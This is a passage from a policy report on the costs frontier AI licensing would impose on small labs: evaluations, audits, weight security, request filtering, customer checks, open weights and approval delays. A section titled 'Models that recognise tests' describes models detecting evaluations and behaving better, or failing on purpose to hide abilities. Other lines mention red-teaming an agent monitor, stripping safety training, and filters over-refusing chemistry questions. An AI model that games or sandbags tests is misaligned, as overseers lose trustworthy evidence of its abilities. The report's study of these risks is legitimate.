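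| First-year hours per company | Official | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting rule | 333, if it covers 15 companies | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |
| California, risk assessment | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California, automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |

Rinehart concludes that officials may be systematically underestimating the burden. The first-year results support this only in part. Claude and Grok gave much higher figures than the officials for both California rules, but ChatGPT's range for automated decisions starts far below the official one. On the reporting rule, the one closest to frontier AI, two of the three models came within about 16 per cent of the Bureau's figure, though Claude's answer was four times ChatGPT's. For later years, all three models' estimates were higher than California's. For risk assessments, they gave 40 to 240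 hours a year, against an official 18 to 36.

These answers are estimates, not measurements, because a language model asked to imagine a compliance officer has no records of hours worked. They may reflect what people write about regulation more than the work compliance requires. Rinehart calls all the estimates "heroic" and presents the exercise as a first test.

His ten-year totals look about ten times too high. He values the official estimate for risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion, but the inputs he quotes are $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year, which add up to less than $0.8 billion over ten years even before discounting. His total of $18 billion to $28 billion for automated decisions has the same problem, and is more than California estimated for the entire package. The hours per company don't depend on these totals.

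Rinehart's point about wages is stronger. The official estimates assume that a company's own employees do the work, but a small company often has to hire a consultant. At $148 an hour, a rate he took from a website that collects contract prices, California's risk assessment would cost $17,760 instead of $6,768. A small AI lab with no compliance staff would also have to pay consultant rates.

He also cites a 2018 review of 200 official paperwork estimates by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Of those estimates, 76 never converted hours into dollars. One understated the cost by as much as $270 million, and another overstated the time by more than 12 million hours. So official paperwork figures are unreliable and can be too high or too low.

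### The laws that nobody has priced

There appears to be no published estimate of what the EU's adopted duties cost the developer of a model with systemic risk. The Commission's 2021 assessment predates those duties, and The Future Society worked from the rejected draft. Developers have had time to learn the cost, since new models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), an online guide to the rules.

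There also seems to be no available estimate of what US state laws on frontier AI cost a developer. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, which focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The fiscal section of the California Legislature's analysis of its law, *SB 53*, covers the state's own spending, including a sum for its Department of Justice that is probably in the low millions of dollars a year.

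The Congressional Budget Office does not appear to have published a cost estimate for the FRONTIER Act either. It normally publishes one after a committee approves a bill. This bill was introduced on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed it still in committee in September. Representative Jay Obernolte, one of the sponsors, was then hoping for a hearing in November, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

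The cost of complying with the FRONTIER Act would be hard to estimate. The bill would require developers of frontier models to have a plan for handling severe risks, report safety incidents to the government, and undergo independent reviews. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a new Commerce Department official would set the minimum requirements for the plans and the rules for licensing reviewers within 180 days. Until then, nobody can say how long a plan must be or how much a reviewer must examine.

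A future Congressional Budget Office estimate might not help a small lab much, because for costs to private companies the Office reports mainly whether the total passes a legal threshold, which is $214 million in 2026. *H.R. 8283, as ordered reported by the House Committee on Foreign Affairs* (2026), the Office's estimate for an unrelated bill, says only that the cost would fall well below the threshold because the bill would affect few people. California likewise requires a full assessment of an agency's regulation only if the economic impact exceeds $50 million. A rule that cost 15 AI developers $3 million each would cost $45 million in total, which is below both thresholds, even if $3 million were more than half of one lab's training budget.

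## The cost of safety evaluations and independent audits

Nobody appears to publish a price for a complete safety evaluation of a frontier model, but some parts have published prices, and evaluators have reported the hours and computation that went into others. Evaluations follow roughly the same order whoever does them. Evaluators choose which risks to test for, build or borrow tests, get the best performance they can out of the model, repeat the runs, compare the results with human performance, check the safeguards, and write up the argument that the model is safe to release.

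### Choosing the risks and building the tests

The cost of deciding which risks to evaluate is mostly specialists' time. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches the evidence a developer would need for a safety case, including a report identifying the risks and a consultation with experts on which abilities would make the model dangerous. If ten experts each spent three days on the consultation at $3,000 a day, the rate The Future Society assumed for outside evaluators, it would cost $90,000.

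A law can save developers part of this work by naming the risks. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped someone with a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evaded control. A developer would still have to work out which capabilities would let its model cause such an incident.

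Building a test is cheap when other people have done most of the work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test made of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom picked them from a catalogue he had already compiled. A Google project had translated 50 of them into a form that a computer can check, and Epoch AI used AI to translate the other 18. Existing software checks the answers.

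Few dangerous abilities are easy to test. For example, no program can confirm that instructions for growing a virus would work in a laboratory, so evaluators have to pay biologists to judge them. Evaluators also have to limit what they share, because a public test might teach people the dangerous steps.

### Drawing out the model's full ability

A model's test score depends on its budget and tools, and after release some users will try harder than the testers did. Evaluators therefore spend time on elicitation, which means improving the prompts, giving the model tools and sometimes training it further on the task. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for this work only when preliminary tests cannot rule out a dangerous ability.

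Epoch AI's tests on Erdős problems show how much elicitation can cost. Epoch AI gave each of five models one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems in a run that cost about $20,000, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then let Astra try again with larger budgets and different set-ups. Astra solved three more problems, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

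Spending eleven times as much raised the number of solved problems from two to five. The successful attempts at the three additional problems cost between $363 and $1,384 each, so the $300 limit would have stopped all of them. The test covered mathematics, but the same shortfall in a test of cyberattack skills would make a dangerous model look safe.

Spending more on an evaluation doesn't guarantee a thorough test. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports that changing the set-up around the model changed the cost of identical tasks by a factor of 33. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and software cost $1,577 and completed 40 per cent of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42 per cent. A developer needs engineers who know which set-ups are worth trying, and a new lab may not have any.

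*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time, which makes their results less reliable. It proposes three levels of access. At the lowest, the evaluator can only send the model requests and read its answers. At the highest, the evaluator can also examine the model's internals and gets comprehensive information about it. Fuller access would improve the test, but the developer would have to provide staff to support the evaluator and security to protect the weights.

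### Running the tests many times

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents (models that use tools to complete tasks in many steps), ran nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, according to Hugging Face, or roughly $4,400 per model for a single pass through all nine. One pass through PaperBench alone, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500, including grading by an AI model.

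A single test run can easily miss an ability that a model has. Astra solved one of the Erdős problems in one of its three attempts. If its true success rate on that problem is one in three, a single attempt would miss the ability 67 per cent of the time, three attempts 30 per cent and eight attempts 4 per cent. Running each test eight times, Hugging Face's standard for a credible result, would raise the cost of the nine benchmarks to about $36,000 per model and the cost of PaperBench to about $76,000.

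Researchers found ways to cut the cost of older question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while ranking models in almost the same order. For agent benchmarks, the best methods cut costs by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Even those savings may not be possible in licensing. Removing most of the tests can leave a ranking nearly unchanged, but a licensing authority wants to know whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing at all, and a smaller sample is more likely to miss it.

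Running nine benchmarks with eight repeats, plus one effort on the scale of Epoch AI's full set of attempts, would cost about $255,000 in computation. That is 4 per cent of a $6 million training run and 0.6 per cent of the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues estimated for GPT-4's final run. This is only a rough guide because none of these tests was designed for licensing, and an authority might require several efforts on that scale. A developer that runs its own model would pay the cost of the chips instead of the retail price, which is usually higher.

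### Comparing the model with people

Evaluators can infer little about danger from a model's score unless they know how well people do on the same task. Measuring human performance can cost much more than running the model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, built RE-Bench, a test of seven research-engineering tasks with a limit of eight hours each. One pass by a model costs $140 to $840 in computation, according to Hugging Face. The human baseline took 71 attempts by experts, or up to 568 hours, which would cost as much as $85,000 at $150 an hour, about what a consultant charges.

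Some comparisons with human experts are cheaper. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition*, mathematicians worked on difficult problems for four and a half hours for a guaranteed $150 each and a share of a $10,000 prize pool. Few experts would spend a week on a test at that rate, and evaluators increasingly need tasks that take a week. METR said in May 2026 that its current tasks could not reliably measure models that can do work that takes skilled people more than about 16 hours. If it built 50 tasks of 40 hours each and paid three experts $150 an hour to attempt every one, the experts' pay alone would cost $900,000.

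Evaluations of biological risk can add the cost of laboratory trials. To learn whether a chatbot helps novices do dangerous laboratory work, evaluators have to compare novices who have the chatbot with novices who don't. One randomised trial of this kind, which used models from mid-2025, had 153 participants. Its cost doesn't seem to have been published, but if each participant had worked 40 hours at $25 an hour, wages would have come to $153,000, before supervisors, materials and laboratory space. A developer can't easily repeat such a trial for every model, and a newer model may be on sale by the time the results are ready.

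### Judging the safeguards and writing up

If a model has a dangerous ability, the developer must show that its safeguards stop people from using that ability. Evaluators test this by attacking the safeguards, and the main cost is their time. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. At $3,000 a day, those 15 working days would cost $45,000 for that part alone.

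The developer then turns the results into a safety case. Buhl and colleagues say it should start by assuming the model is unsafe, state an acceptable level of risk, and argue from the evidence that the model stays below it. Their example sets the limit at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. An independent reviewer then checks the argument. The example allows for some improvement after release, as users find better prompts and tools, but the developer would have to write a new safety case once the model improved by more than that.

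### Why a cheap model can be expensive to evaluate

The cost of an evaluation depends more on what a model can do than on what it cost to train. The developer of a weak model can argue that the model can't cause a catastrophe, and a few tests may be enough to support that. Buhl and colleagues point out that this argument fails for more capable models, whose developers have to show that the safeguards work or that the model won't use its abilities to cause harm. The developer then pays to test the safeguards as well as the abilities. More capable models also need longer and harder tasks, which cost more to run and to compare with human performance.

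Much of the rest is a fixed cost for each model, however cheaply the developer trained it. A small lab that distils a stronger model can save a lot on computation if its own model is cheaper to run, but it doesn't save on the biologists or the writing. Hugging Face notes that reading a million tokens (short pieces of text) cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

A newcomer can avoid some of these costs by reusing other people's work.

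| Step | What the money buys | Observed price or quantity | What a newcomer can reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing risks | Specialists' time | No published price | Risk lists in laws and other developers' frameworks |
| Building tests | Specialists, software | Epoch AI: 68 problems, 50 already in usable form | Public test suites |
| Drawing out ability | Computation, engineers | Epoch AI: $20,000 for one pass, over $220,000 for all attempts | Published set-ups, though they need adapting |
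| Repeating runs | Computation | About $36,000 for nine benchmarks run eight times, calculated from Hugging Face | Nothing, because the runs must use the new model |
| Comparing with people | Experts, novices, laboratories | Hugging Face: 71 expert attempts for RE-Bench | Published human results |
| Judging safeguards | Attackers' time | METR: one person for three weeks on part of a system | Attack methods, but not results |
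| Writing up | Staff, an independent reviewer | No published price | The structure of other safety cases |

The tests and the human results are the most valuable items to reuse, since they are expensive to produce and cost almost nothing to copy. Hugging Face complains that groups often pay for the same run several times because they publish a single score and not the detailed records that others could build on. The EvalEval Coalition has developed a shared format for those records, which would help small labs as well as researchers.

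Public tests, however, become less useful once their answers appear online, because models can learn the answers in training and score well without having the ability being tested. Epoch AI published its set of 68 Erdős problems on 1 September 2026, and none had a known solution as of August. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of them (Epoch AI, 2026). A regulator that relied on public tests would have to keep replacing them, and one that relied on secret tests would have to run them itself or trust evaluators to keep them secret.

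### Auditing a company

An evaluation tests a model, while an audit examines whether the company follows its own safety rules. Auditors read internal records, interview staff and check who has the authority to stop a release. They repeat this work every year, whether or not the company releases a model.

The FRONTIER Act would require two separate checks. Large developers would hire an auditor every year to report whether they had followed their published safety plans. The very largest would also hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the plans were good enough. The verifier would report at least every six months and could be asked for an extra assessment at any time. After each report, the developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it would fix the problems, which would also create regular work for its own staff.

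There seems to be no published fee for such an audit. If three auditors each spent six weeks a year at a company and charged $3,000 a day, the audit would cost $270,000. For a developer at the bill's threshold of $1 billion in AI spending over three years, that would be less than 0.1 per cent of an average year's spending. For a lab with one $6 million training run a year, it would be 4.5 per cent of the cost of that run. The bill exempts such a lab, but a licensing law with a lower threshold might not.

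METR has tried assessing companies as well as models. Its *Why donate?* describes a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI of the risk that AI agents working inside a company might act against its wishes. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) notes that Anthropic has also begun giving METR researchers access similar to an employee's. Such access lets auditors see problems that testing the released model would miss, but a small lab would need someone to supervise visitors who could see its trade secrets.

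### Who does the work and who pays

Few organisations can do this work, and METR, the best-known, is small. Its operating budget was about $8.2 million in 2025, according to *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC* on the charity database Impala. *Model Evaluation and Threat Research* on GiveRadar, another charity database, gives its annual revenue as $14 million, which may be for a different year. Either figure is less than 3 per cent of what xAI spent on training Grok 4.

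METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses large amounts of free computing from them. It relies on donations and has a small contract with the European AI Office. Its evaluations therefore cost a developer little beyond computing and staff time. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR has to compete with frontier labs for staff because it needs people who can follow the labs' increasingly complicated safety arguments. A newcomer can't pay METR to evaluate its model, and METR has little reason to choose a small lab over the companies with the most capable models.

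If evaluators charge developers, more evaluators can stay in business, but they will depend on income from the companies they judge. Lorica compares this arrangement with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the banks whose securities they rated and gave top grades to many bad mortgage products. He would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which tests the safety of products against independent standards.

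The FRONTIER Act includes several measures to limit the conflict of interest. A developer could not make an auditor's fee depend on the findings, and neither could own a financial interest in the other. A verifier would have to disclose its funding sources and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The Commerce Department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored the warning. Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless they had committed wilful misconduct. This immunity should lower their insurance costs and attract more verifiers, but it would remove one reason for them to be careful.

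Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers and campaigns for it, argues that competition between them would improve their methods faster than any rule Congress could write. Amuse on X, a conservative newsletter, worries that there will be too few assessors for them to compete. In its view, a firm with $5 billion in revenue can keep a scarce assessor on retainer, while a lab of 12 engineers cannot. It wants published waiting times, written reasons for rejections and a right to take evidence from one assessor to another, so that developers who switch need not repeat a year's work. It also concedes that competition could reward lenient assessors, since developers might look for one that will pass them.

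Because verifiers are scarce, the bill would not require very large developers to hire one until a year after the Commerce Department had licensed the first with room for a client. This avoids a rule that nobody could obey, but a single such verifier would be enough to start the one-year period for every company. The Government Accountability Office would report each year on how many verifiers there were, whether they could meet demand and what kept others out. Amuse on X calls this review useful but late, because it would describe a shortage after the duty to hire had begun. A general licensing rule would increase demand more than this bill, because small and new developers would be competing for the same assessors. The six companies that promised to hire external auditors by 31 December are already adding to demand.

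### What governments can test

Government testers could spare developers much of the cost of safety evaluations. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology plans to give the AI Security Institute £66 million in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30.

Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Congress allocated CAISI $10 million last year, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for more. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that also wants more funding for CAISI, puts the center's operating budget at $15 million. At $1.30 to the pound, the British institute has five to eight times as much as CAISI. Representative Jay Obernolte, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, has said that CAISI probably needs close to $100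 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

CAISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, all very large or heavily funded companies. A small lab may find it hard to get the same attention from an agency with so little money. Under a licensing law, the government would have to test every covered model, and without a much larger budget it would have to test less or make developers wait.

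Small labs also lose when the government keeps its test results private. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. If those reports are right, other developers can't learn from CAISI's methods or compare their own models with its results, and each has to pay for work the government has already done.

Good testing does not ensure that a licensing authority will base its decision on the results. When the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, CAISI seems to have tested the model only days beforehand, and its findings seem to have had little influence, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A developer that pays for a thorough evaluation needs some assurance that the authority will act on it.

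### Models that recognise tests

Evaluations have weaknesses that more money does not automatically fix. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Hugging Face reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks in the original version of one customer-service benchmark, and that errors in the testing environment affected about 40 per cent of runs on two other benchmarks.

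A more serious objection is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in use. Evaluators have reported models writing in their reasoning that a scenario looks artificial. This matters most for tests of behaviour, such as whether a model will deceive its users, because the model only has to behave well until the test ends. To hide an ability, it would have to fail a test on purpose. Further training on the task can sometimes expose that, which is another reason to pay for elicitation.

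Suppose an authority thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is unsafe, and its tests catch 80 per cent of unsafe models and never fail a safe one. If the model passes, the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 2 per cent. If half of the unsafe models that would have failed instead detect the tests and pass by behaving safely, the tests catch only 40 per cent of unsafe models, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 6 per cent. The developer pays the same amount for about half the reduction in risk.

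Repeating the tests helps little, because a model that recognises a scenario as a test once will probably do so again. Evaluators would do better to make the scenarios more realistic, examine the model's internals or monitor its behaviour after release. The first two require more specialist work and more access to the model, so a small lab would pay more for the same degree of confidence.

Some defenders of testing would reply that a flawed test is still worth its price if it might prevent a large enough harm. That is reasonable for society as a whole, but it doesn't reduce what the developer pays. The argument supports public funding of evaluations more strongly than it supports charging each small lab the full cost.

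## The cost of securing a model and restricting access to it

A developer whose model passes its evaluations may still have to meet conditions on how it stores the model and who can use it. A licensing authority could require the developer to protect the weights from theft, filter dangerous requests, check who its customers are and release the model in stages.

Anthropic's (2026) proposal for federal law suggests how far the security conditions could reach. It would require large developers to protect the whole environment in which they build and run models, including from their own staff. They would regularly pay people to try to break in, and tell the government the kinds of weakness found and whether they had fixed them. Outside evaluators with privileged access to a model would need matching security, which would raise the price of evaluations. The proposal exempts any developer that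 earns no more than $500 million a year from AI and spends no more than $1 billion a year on AI research, but a licensing law could impose the same requirements on smaller developers.

### Five levels of security

The usual scale comes from a 2024 report for RAND, a US research organisation. In it, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues grade a developer's security by the strongest attacker it could probably stop:

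- **SL1:** amateurs.
- **SL2:** professional hackers who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once.
- **SL3:** criminal syndicates, and insiders such as a disloyal employee.
- **SL4:** the routine operations of leading state hacking organisations.
- **SL5:** the top-priority operations of the most capable of those organisations.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, Irregular's summary of the report that the security company's head co-wrote, lists 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights. A developer can deal with the attackers at SL1 and SL2 mostly by buying ordinary security products and using them properly. SL3 is a bigger step for a small lab, because the lab has to guard against its own staff. In a lab of 12, the same few engineers train, store and run the model, so there may be nobody left to check on them. Above SL3, the developer needs measures that few companies use,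 such as keeping the weights encrypted even while the chips are working on them.

Nobody seems to have published what it costs to reach SL3, SL4 or SL5. SL5, the highest level, may currently be unattainable at any price. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national effort to reach it, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 attempt to turn the level into requirements for data centres, is a first revision. A licence that required SL5 today would stop incumbents as well as newcomers.

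The requirement could also extend beyond the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies a similar five-level scale to the techniques that make models better, and lists 44 ways to steal them. A thief can copy weights as a file, but techniques are scattered across source code, messages and people's memories, and an employee can give one away in conversation. Protecting them would mean securing laptops and meetings as well as the data centre. A lab that publishes its methods would not need to protect them.

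### Prices from defence and cloud computing

The nearest official prices come from the US Department of Defense (DoD), which requires many contractors to obtain a cybersecurity certificate. Level 2 of the scheme covers sensitive but unclassified information. Level 3 adds protection against skilled attackers with large resources. DoD (2024) estimated the costs separately for small and larger firms:

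| | Small firm | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 assessment | $101,752 | $112,345 |
| Level 3 assessment | $9,050 | $39,021 |
| Extra security for Level 3, once | $2.7 million | $21.1 million |
| Upkeep of that security, each year | $490,000 | $4.12 million |
| Total in the first year | $3.3 million | $25.4 million |

The Level 2 assessment is almost a fixed cost, since a small firm pays 91 per cent of what a larger one does. The outside assessors need fewer hours for a small firm than for a larger one (120 against 200), but DoD expects the small firm to hire outside IT help at $260 an hour, while the larger firm uses its own specialists at $36 to $97 an hour. By contrast, the security itself at Level 3 costs a small firm about an eighth of what it costs a larger one, because DoD assumes that small firms have simpler networks.

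A small AI lab doesn't fit either column because it may have 20 employees, like a small contractor, and a cluster of thousands of chips, like a very large one. If it rents the cluster, the cloud company handles most of the physical security and recovers the cost through its prices. The lab would have to choose among cloud companies that met the authority's standard, and might pay more for the same chips.

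A small firm's first-year total is 55 per cent of the cost of a $6 million training run, and 5 to 12 per cent of the $27 million to $63 million research budget extrapolated for DeepSeek above. The larger firm's total is about 5 per cent of the $490 million that xAI spent on training Grok 4. Security costs would therefore be a heavy burden for a small lab that trains one cheap model a year, but a modest one for a well-funded entrant.

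These figures may be too low for AI. DoD left out the cost of putting the Level 2 protections in place because its contractors were already required to have them, although its Inspector General had found that many did not apply them consistently. A lab that had never worked for the military would have to pay for those protections too. DoD also assumed that every firm would pass the first time. The scheme protects documents on company networks, whereas model weights sit on machines that researchers use all day and that may also handle customers' requests. The Level 3 figures are the judgement of DoD's own experts, and DoD only began writing the certificates into contracts on 10 November 2025 (DoD, 2025).

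Cloud companies that sell to US agencies need a security authorisation from a programme called FedRAMP, and some have reported what it cost them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) questioned 13 of these companies for *Cloud Security*, and eight estimated what they had spent on authorisation between 2020 and 2022. The estimates ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and averaged about $1.55 million. Much of the spread comes from what each company counted. One reported $367,000 for the outside assessor alone, while a small business reported $3 million, which also covered staff, contractors and changes to its systems. The $3 million is close to DoD's Level 3 figure for a small firm, but both numbers are rough and the match may be a coincidence. GAO warns that its sample is too small to represent the industry.

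Eight of the companies told GAO that adapting a service to the government's requirements was slow and expensive, in several cases because they had built it for commercial customers. Four ended up running separate commercial and government versions of the same functions. A lab that applied for a licence only after training its model would risk similar rebuilding costs. The cost of meeting the government's requirements may have fallen since. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, has reduced the documentation and automated some of the checks, and GSA (2025) says authorisations now take about five weeks instead of more than a year.

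An incumbent already guards its weights because they are valuable trade secrets, so only part of any of these sums would be a compliance cost for it. Its own interest may not justify enough protection, though. A RAND review of security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries found that overseers had introduced them because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. A lab that intends to publish its weights has almost no commercial reason to protect them, so nearly all of the cost would be a compliance cost.

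### Filtering requests

A developer that runs its own model can screen the traffic with classifiers, which are smaller models that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper by Anthropic's researchers, found that classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run the model and raised the share of real users' requests it refused by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that a newer version added only about 1 per cent to the computation and refused about 0.05 per cent of harmless requests. The newer version needs less computation because it runs a small check on every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

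For a lab that spends $5 million a year on running its model, the early system would cost about $1.2 million a year in extra computation and the later one about $50,000. Of a million requests a day, the early system would refuse up to 3,800 that the model would otherwise have answered, and the later one about 500. Arguments against licensing that rely on the 2025 figures are therefore out of date. To get results similar to the later system's, however, a small lab would need engineers to build such a system for its own model and keep it working as the model changes. Before it had any customers, the lab would spend about €425,000 on two engineers for six months, at the salary The Future Society assumed for researchers.

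Some customers are also affected much more than the average. The early classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of the chemistry questions in one general test of knowledge, but 26 per cent of those in GPQA, a graduate-level test. They performed worst on questions that working chemists might ask. A large developer with millions of ordinary users would barely notice these errors, but a small lab selling an assistant to chemists could wrongly refuse about a quarter of their questions. In the researchers' tests, a larger classifier made fewer of these mistakes for the same level of protection, so the lab could refuse fewer questions by paying for more computation.

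### Customer checks and staged release

Customer checks can reduce the problem, because a developer that knows a customer is a chemical company can relax the filter for it. Checking an organisation costs much more than checking an individual. If an automated identity check cost $2, screening 50,000 users would cost $100,000. Spending 20 staff hours on each of 200 organisations that wanted fuller access would cost about $226,000, at the $56.40 an hour that California's economists used. The lab would also have to build the sign-up system, keep the records secure and repeat the checks when customers changed owners. None of these costs is ruinous, but a young lab may have no staff to do any of this work.

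Customer checks have to collect the right information from the start. When the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models in June, the company could not tell which of its users were US citizens and switched the models off for everyone, according to Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so it can collect customers' nationality. A small developer is unlikely to have prepared for a condition that one of the richest had not. Asking for passports would also drive away some legitimate customers, particularly those who could download a rival model without identifying themselves.

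In a staged release, a developer first gives a model to a small group of customers and adds others later. Mondaq describes two cases from 2026. In April, Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for the public and gave it to a few dozen cybersecurity vendors, technology companies and government users, in a programme called Glasswing. Later, the administration reportedly asked OpenAI to initially limit GPT-5.6 to a smaller group of approved organisations. Neither company seems to have published what the restriction cost in staff or sales.

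Lost sales are likely to be the larger part of the cost. If a model would bring in $2 million a month without restrictions, and the customers allowed in at first would account for a tenth of that, two months of restriction would cost the developer $3.6 million in revenue. The loss would be smaller to the extent that customers waited and bought later, but some would sign up with a competitor and stay there. A funded entrant has no earlier model to sell in the meantime, and may have few relationships with the kind of organisation that an authority would approve first.

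Anthropic suggests that, in extreme cases, an agency might be able to order a developer to restrict a model even after its full release. It also suggests limits on that power, such as requiring the agency to go to court. An investor in a company with a single product would still have to allow for the risk of such an order.

Some of these costs come once, some come every year and others grow with the number of customers:

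| Condition | Paid once | Paid every year | Grows with use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing the weights | $2.7 million for a small firm (DoD, Level 3) | $490,000 (DoD, Level 3) | Little |
| Security certificate | Little | About $35,000 for a small firm (DoD, Level 2, averaged over three years) | Nothing |
| Filtering | Building the classifiers | Updating them | 1 to 24 per cent more computation; customers whose requests the filter refuses |
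| Customer checks | Sign-up and record systems | Repeat checks | Staff time for each organisation |
| Staged release | Sales lost before full release | Nothing | Nothing after full release |

Costs that grow with use are easier for a small lab to cover, since it pays them only when it has customers. It has to pay to secure the weights before it has any customers, whether or not the model ever sells.

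### When the developer publishes the weights

All of this assumes that the developer keeps the weights and runs the model itself. *Security*, a talk on protecting weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, sets open-weight models aside as "a whole other situation". Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot take them back or see the requests sent to those copies. It can publish a filter alongside the model, but users can leave it out. It can ask for identification before a download, but one person who downloads the file can repost it for everyone else.

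A licence that required filtering or customer checks would therefore amount to a ban on publishing model weights. The developer would have to host the model itself. Renting one server with eight chips, at $2 an hour for each chip, costs about $140,000 a year, and a large model may need many servers to answer customers quickly. The developer would also need billing, support and security, as well as the filters and checks. It would lose the users who chose its model because they could run it privately, and probably many who chose it because it was free.

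Some of the cost would fall on other developers. Small labs can use the strongest open models for free as teachers, training their own models on the outputs. If those open models disappeared, the labs would have to pay for access to a closed model whose owner permits this use, or train a teacher model themselves.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue for imposing the condition on the most capable models. A developer that hosts its model can watch for abuse, cut off a customer, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model, and it gives up all of these options by publishing. They also argue that an evaluation of the original model reveals little about the versions other people make from it. Researchers have stripped the safety training from published models for a few hundred dollars, far less than the cost of any evaluation discussed above. An authority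 that approved the original would in effect be approving thousands of untested versions.

Toh and Jain also list the benefits of open weights: private use, adaptation to neglected languages and fields, reproducible research, independent audits, and less dependence on a few companies. They cite a 2024 review in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and act later. Models have become much more capable since then, so the review is weak evidence about today's frontier. Its method still makes sense, because a restriction should depend on how much danger the new model adds. If people can already download an equally capable model, banning another does its developer great harm and protects almost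 nobody. A national licence also cannot stop developers abroad from publishing, although it can keep the most capable domestic models from adding to what is available.

Toh and Jain would keep open weights for weaker models and limit the most capable ones to hosted access for vetted users. The way they sort models creates a difficulty for small labs. They rate each model on capability, autonomy, field of use and purpose, and the highest rating decides its tier, so a modest model that can work unsupervised for long periods could end up in the top tier. A model may also move up a tier if other people can remove its safeguards, which is probably true of nearly every open-weight model at present. It would stay there until its developer showed that it was harmless even without safeguards.

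That is a fair test for a model that might help someone build a weapon, because no condition can take effect after the weights are public. For a model well below that level, the test would impose the largest cost in this section, the loss of the developer's whole business model, to prevent a harm the model probably can't cause. An authority could reduce that cost by requiring a period of hosted access before the developer publishes the weights. The lab would still have to pay for servers and wait for its users, but it would keep its business. The authority would see how people used the model while it could still stop the release.

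## The cost of waiting for approval

A finished model earns nothing until its developer can release it. Meanwhile the developer still pays its staff and its computing bills, and rivals release models that make its own less valuable. The Future Society left the cost of this delay out of its estimate. For a developer that spends heavily and has no revenue, the delay could cost more than evaluation and paperwork combined.

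### Estimating the cost of a delay

A simple formula covers most of it:

cost of delay = days waited × daily spending attributable to the wait + sales lost for good

A funded entrant that spends $1 billion a year spends $2.74 million a day, or about $82 million in 30 days. That is an upper bound on the first part of the formula, because most of this spending would happen anyway and still produces something. Researchers can start on the next model, and the chips can run experiments, which used most of the research computing at the companies Denain and Wu studied.

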